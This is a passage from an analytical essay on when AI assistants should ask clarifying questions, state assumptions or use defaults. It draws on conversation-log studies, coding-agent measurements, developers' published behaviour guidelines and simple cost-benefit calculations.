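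| The user left something out and the model misread the request | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| The model alone, mainly through limited abilities or invented facts | 38.6% | 19.2% |
| The user had adversarial aims | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Underspecified requests therefore contributed to friction in about 30% of all conversations. In more than two thirds of those, the model also misread the user, as one would expect if it often guessed wrong instead of asking.

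The assistant need not ask about every gap. Users left a great deal open, and their requests averaged 2.74 on a six-point scale of precision. The most common score was 2, meaning a general direction without much precision. Yet half of the conversations had no friction, so many of the gaps must have been harmless, guessable or unnoticed.

The rate per conversation can also be much higher than the rate per detail. Suppose each conversation leaves ten details open, and the friction in 30% of conversations comes from one wrong guess each. The assistant then guesses wrong on 3% of the open details. If half of its guesses about details that matter are wrong, as in the A/B example, users care about only 6% of the open details. That is below the 10% at which a question becomes worthwhile when the penalty for asking is 0.05. An assistant that asked about everything would ask ten questions per conversation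 to prevent 0.3 mistakes. The figure of ten details is invented, but the calculation shows why an assistant has to work out which details matter, even when underspecified requests often cause trouble.

The percentages are rough. Shao and colleagues compared the model's labels for each question with their own on ten conversations from a public dataset. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the instructions until all of them matched. Even without that tuning, a classifier that is wrong one time in five would label all ten correctly about 11% of the time. The definition of friction also includes repeated rounds of clarification, so some useful questions probably count as friction.

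### How users respond when something goes wrong

Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of conversations with friction. Most often, they repaired the misunderstanding directly, for example by correcting the output or supplying missing information. These repairs led to a productive outcome 61.8% of the time. Rewording the request without changing its substance was less reliable and had an unproductive outcome in 19.8% of cases.

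This is a reason to be careful about picking first and relying on corrections. In the earlier example with a 60% chance that the user cares, the 0.91 value for picking assumed every correction would work. If only 62% of corrections work, and failed ones are just as burdensome, that value falls to about 0.80, which equals the value of the hedge and is only slightly above the 0.75 for asking. This adjustment is rough because a "productive" outcome isn't quite the same as a successful correction.

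Some corrections contain almost no information about what the user wants. In *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That*, Illingworth (2026) applied the Stanford categories to 366 of his own sessions over three weeks. In 71.8% of the moments when something went wrong, he told the system it was wrong and left it to find the solution. He named a specific error in only 3.8%. He is one user, and the Stanford study did not cover agents like the one he used, but his habit is a poor fit for methods such as REVOIR, which count what the assistant would learn from a correction as part of the benefit of acting.

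In the Stanford data, some users chose "no preference" when something had gone wrong, presumably from a list of options. Shao and colleagues group them with users who gave terse commands or expressed vague dissatisfaction, and label the whole group passive. "No preference" could be a good answer from someone who doesn't mind, but the published grouping doesn't distinguish that person from someone who has given up explaining.

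### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped to ask for clarification with how often users interrupted it, across 500,000 sessions. Both were more common on complex tasks, but the agent's questions increased faster. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The software company Cosmic reports in a blog post about the study that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

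A language model sorted the reasons for both. The table gives the five most common on each side.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
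| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Indifference is rarely an issue when the agent needs a password or a test result. It matters most in the largest group of cases, where the agent offers a choice of approaches. A programmer may care a lot about which database her project uses, or she may only want the program to work.

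If these shares also hold for the most complex tasks, Claude Code offered a choice of approaches in about 5.7% of turns on those tasks, and users interrupted with missing context or corrections in about 2.3%. Some of the agent's questions will have prevented interruptions, and nobody recorded how many of the choices mattered to the user, so these figures don't show that it asks too much. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

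Experienced users seem to prefer correcting the agent rather than approving its actions in advance. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions. That share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. This fits the theory that acting first is better when mistakes are easy to undo. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

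A reversible mistake can still waste a lot of time. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. If the agent makes a wrong assumption at the start of a long turn, the user may have to discard all the work that depends on it. If the agent stops to ask halfway through, it may have to wait until the user comes back. A question is therefore most useful at the start of a long task, while the user is still there and little work depends on the answer.

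### When a user accepts a default

Logs record what users do but usually not why. Suppose the assistant books a room on the fourth floor and the office worker doesn't comment. She may be indifferent to the floor, or she may have wanted the fourth. She may have preferred another floor but decided that changing the booking wasn't worth the trouble, or she may not have noticed which floor the room is on.

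Silence is normal in these conversations, so it is weak evidence for any of these explanations. Shao and colleagues report that users were "blunt" in 81.5% of conversations, meaning that they made terse requests without acknowledging what the assistant had produced. A fall in complaints is also ambiguous without a separate measure of success, because people may have stopped bothering to complain. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions in Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Success on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so it is unlikely that staff had just given up on correcting it.

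People accept defaults even when the stakes are high. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Of those employees, 86% participated, compared with 49% of people hired the year before, who had to sign up themselves. It seems unlikely that so many people were indifferent to saving for retirement.

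An experiment could separate some of the explanations by randomly changing the default and making it easier to switch. The table shows what each kind of user would do, assuming she notices the floor.

| User | Default: fourth floor | Default: second floor | Default: second floor, with a one-click switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Wants the fourth floor and will take the trouble to change | Keeps it | Changes it | Changes it |
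| Wants the fourth floor but finds changing too much trouble | Keeps it | Keeps it | Changes it |

All three users look the same in the first column, and an ordinary log contains only that column if the assistant always books the fourth floor. The second column identifies the satisfied user, and the third separates the resigned user from the indifferent one. This resembles the small-improvement test, except that the experimenter removes an obstacle instead of adding a pound. It has a similar weakness, since an undecided user might keep the default in all three cases.

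### What OpenAI tells its models

Developers have to set rules without knowing which of these users they are dealing with. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, tells the assistant in its 27 October 2025 version to weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. This is the decision-theory rule in words. The assistant should first look for the missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web. It should then attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and the listed changes do not mention clarifying questions.

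The examples show how OpenAI applies the rule.

| Request | Approved response | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction | Stated assumption |
| A Valentine's Day card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories | Question |
| The roster of "the Giants" | Ask which of three teams, or answer for San Francisco if the assistant remembers that the user is a fan | Question, or guess from context |
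| Translate a program into JavaScript and output only code | Name the assumed runtime in a comment inside the code | Stated assumption |
| Questions to ask "my nurse" before a procedure | Write "your nurse" instead of "her" | Hedge |

"Rochester" and "the Giants" are both ambiguous, but only "the Giants" justifies a clarifying question. One plausible reason is that the best guess about Rochester is more likely to be right. In the nurse example, hedging has almost no drawback, because "your nurse" is correct for everyone and no longer than the alternative.

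The card is the hardest case. OpenAI treats a generic card as a violation because it "would not really advance the conversation". This rule is reasonable for a user who has a funny card in mind. But a user who doesn't mind would be happy with any decent card, and one who hasn't decided might learn more from two short drafts than from a question about tone.

OpenAI also tells the assistant to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person, partly to avoid trivial questions. This works for many details that the assistant can guess. M R and colleagues point out that people don't omit details at random and often leave out what seems obvious to them. The rule works less well for someone with unusual tastes, as in the model by Park and colleagues, where defaults that suit the majority leave everyone else worse off.

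The Model Spec requires agents that act in the world to have an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which covers what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must check with the user. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. It lists its plan in a single message, including an assumed preference for non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections before it books anything. The user only has to correct the details she minds, but she still has to read the list, and her "yes" doesn't show which items she cared about.

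OpenAI warns that too many confirmations could train people to approve everything automatically. An approval would then be no better evidence of what they want than silence. OpenAI says an agent that is still unsure should make assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios, much like the shared-action rule in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. It should also prefer actions that are easy to reverse, for example by offering to archive old promotional emails that a user wants deleted.

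### Anthropic's and Microsoft's rules

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should find the most plausible reading of what people want, including standards they would not think to mention, such as keeping to the programming language they are already using. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for a way to ask while it continues working, or make choices that are clear to the user and easy to reverse.

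Microsoft's *Pattern 10A*, "Disambiguate before acting", is for designers of AI products whose systems can calculate their own uncertainty and list the likely interpretations. The designer sets a confidence threshold and should consider letting the system act without asking when it is confident enough. If its confidence is extremely low, the designer should consider switching the feature off. In between, the system asks the user or offers a list of options. Horvitz's LookOut similarly did nothing, asked or acted depending on a probability.

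| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | A wrong guess would be too costly, or the request is too unclear to attempt | The request is genuinely ambiguous | Confidence is below the threshold, and the system can list likely options |
| State an assumption | A question would be trivial | The task is long and the choice is easy to reverse | Not covered by this pattern |
| Use a default | Context or ordinary preferences suggest an answer | One reading is clearly the most plausible | Confidence is above the threshold |

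The office worker doesn't mind which floor she gets. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant should pick one and perhaps state it, because a wrong assumption would do no harm. Anthropic's rule probably leads to the same result, since the most plausible reading of her request is that either floor will do. Microsoft's pattern doesn't tell designers to measure how confident the system is that she will be content, so a system that follows it may instead measure how confident it is about which floor she would choose, and interrupt her.

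Microsoft warns that questions interrupt the user's flow and says designers should prevent endless rounds of clarification. For a long or open list, it recommends putting the most probable option first. This saves time for people who have a preference, but people who don't may click the first option just because it comes first. If the system learns from those clicks, it will treat the effect of its own ordering as a user preference.

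### Whether models follow the rules

Models do not always meet the targets that rules of this kind set. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering every policy section of the Model Spec that concerns text. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts cover 225 points, with fewer than three prompts per point on average, and leave out agents, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well a model decides when to ask.

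The rules also differ from what models do on long research tasks. OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while controlling side effects, and the Model Spec favours stating the assumptions they make. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested GPT-5.4 with search tools and found that it most often gave no sign that anything was missing.

### Skip buttons

A product can also let users leave a choice to the assistant. Glean's *Clarifying questions* describes a workplace assistant that may show one to three questions before a substantial task, such as making a presentation. The questions cover things like the audience or the emphasis, and each has two to four clickable options, a text field for other answers and a Skip button. If the user skips, Glean continues with "reasonable defaults". It does not ask these questions before a factual answer or a document search.

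The distinction between tasks makes sense. Suppose that answering the questions takes 20 seconds and a badly framed presentation wastes five minutes. The ratio of these times is 20/300, or about 0.07, so asking is worthwhile when the chance that the user cares is above 13%. If a wrong factual answer takes only ten seconds to correct, the same questions would waste more time than they could save, and the assistant should never ask them.

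A Skip button makes a question more worthwhile because it reduces the burden on people who don't mind. Let c be the cost of answering and s the cost of skipping. In the A/B example, asking now costs pc + (1 − p)s on average and still adds p/2 to the expected result, so it is worthwhile when

p > s / (0.5 − c + s).

With c = 0.05 and s = 0.01, the assistant should ask when p is above about 2%, rather than 10%. This assumes the user can see at a glance what the question is about. If she has to stop work and read three questions before deciding to skip them, s is almost as large as c and the button makes little difference.

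The calculation also assumes that only indifferent users skip. If half of the people who care also skip, the threshold rises to about 4%, and that half get the default. Krosnick and colleagues saw the same problem with "no opinion" answers in surveys. A user may also skip because she hasn't decided or doesn't understand the options. Glean treats all these skips the same way, and its description of the feature includes no test of whether the questions or the defaults improve the results.

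Offering two buttons instead of one would help distinguish users who don't care from users who don't know enough to choose. Users could press "Either is fine" to have the assistant pick and not raise the matter again, or "Help me decide" to see examples or an explanation of the difference. A company could check whether people use the first button honestly by giving those who press it a randomly chosen option, with an easy way to switch. If they switch much more often from one option than from the other, many of them did have a preference.
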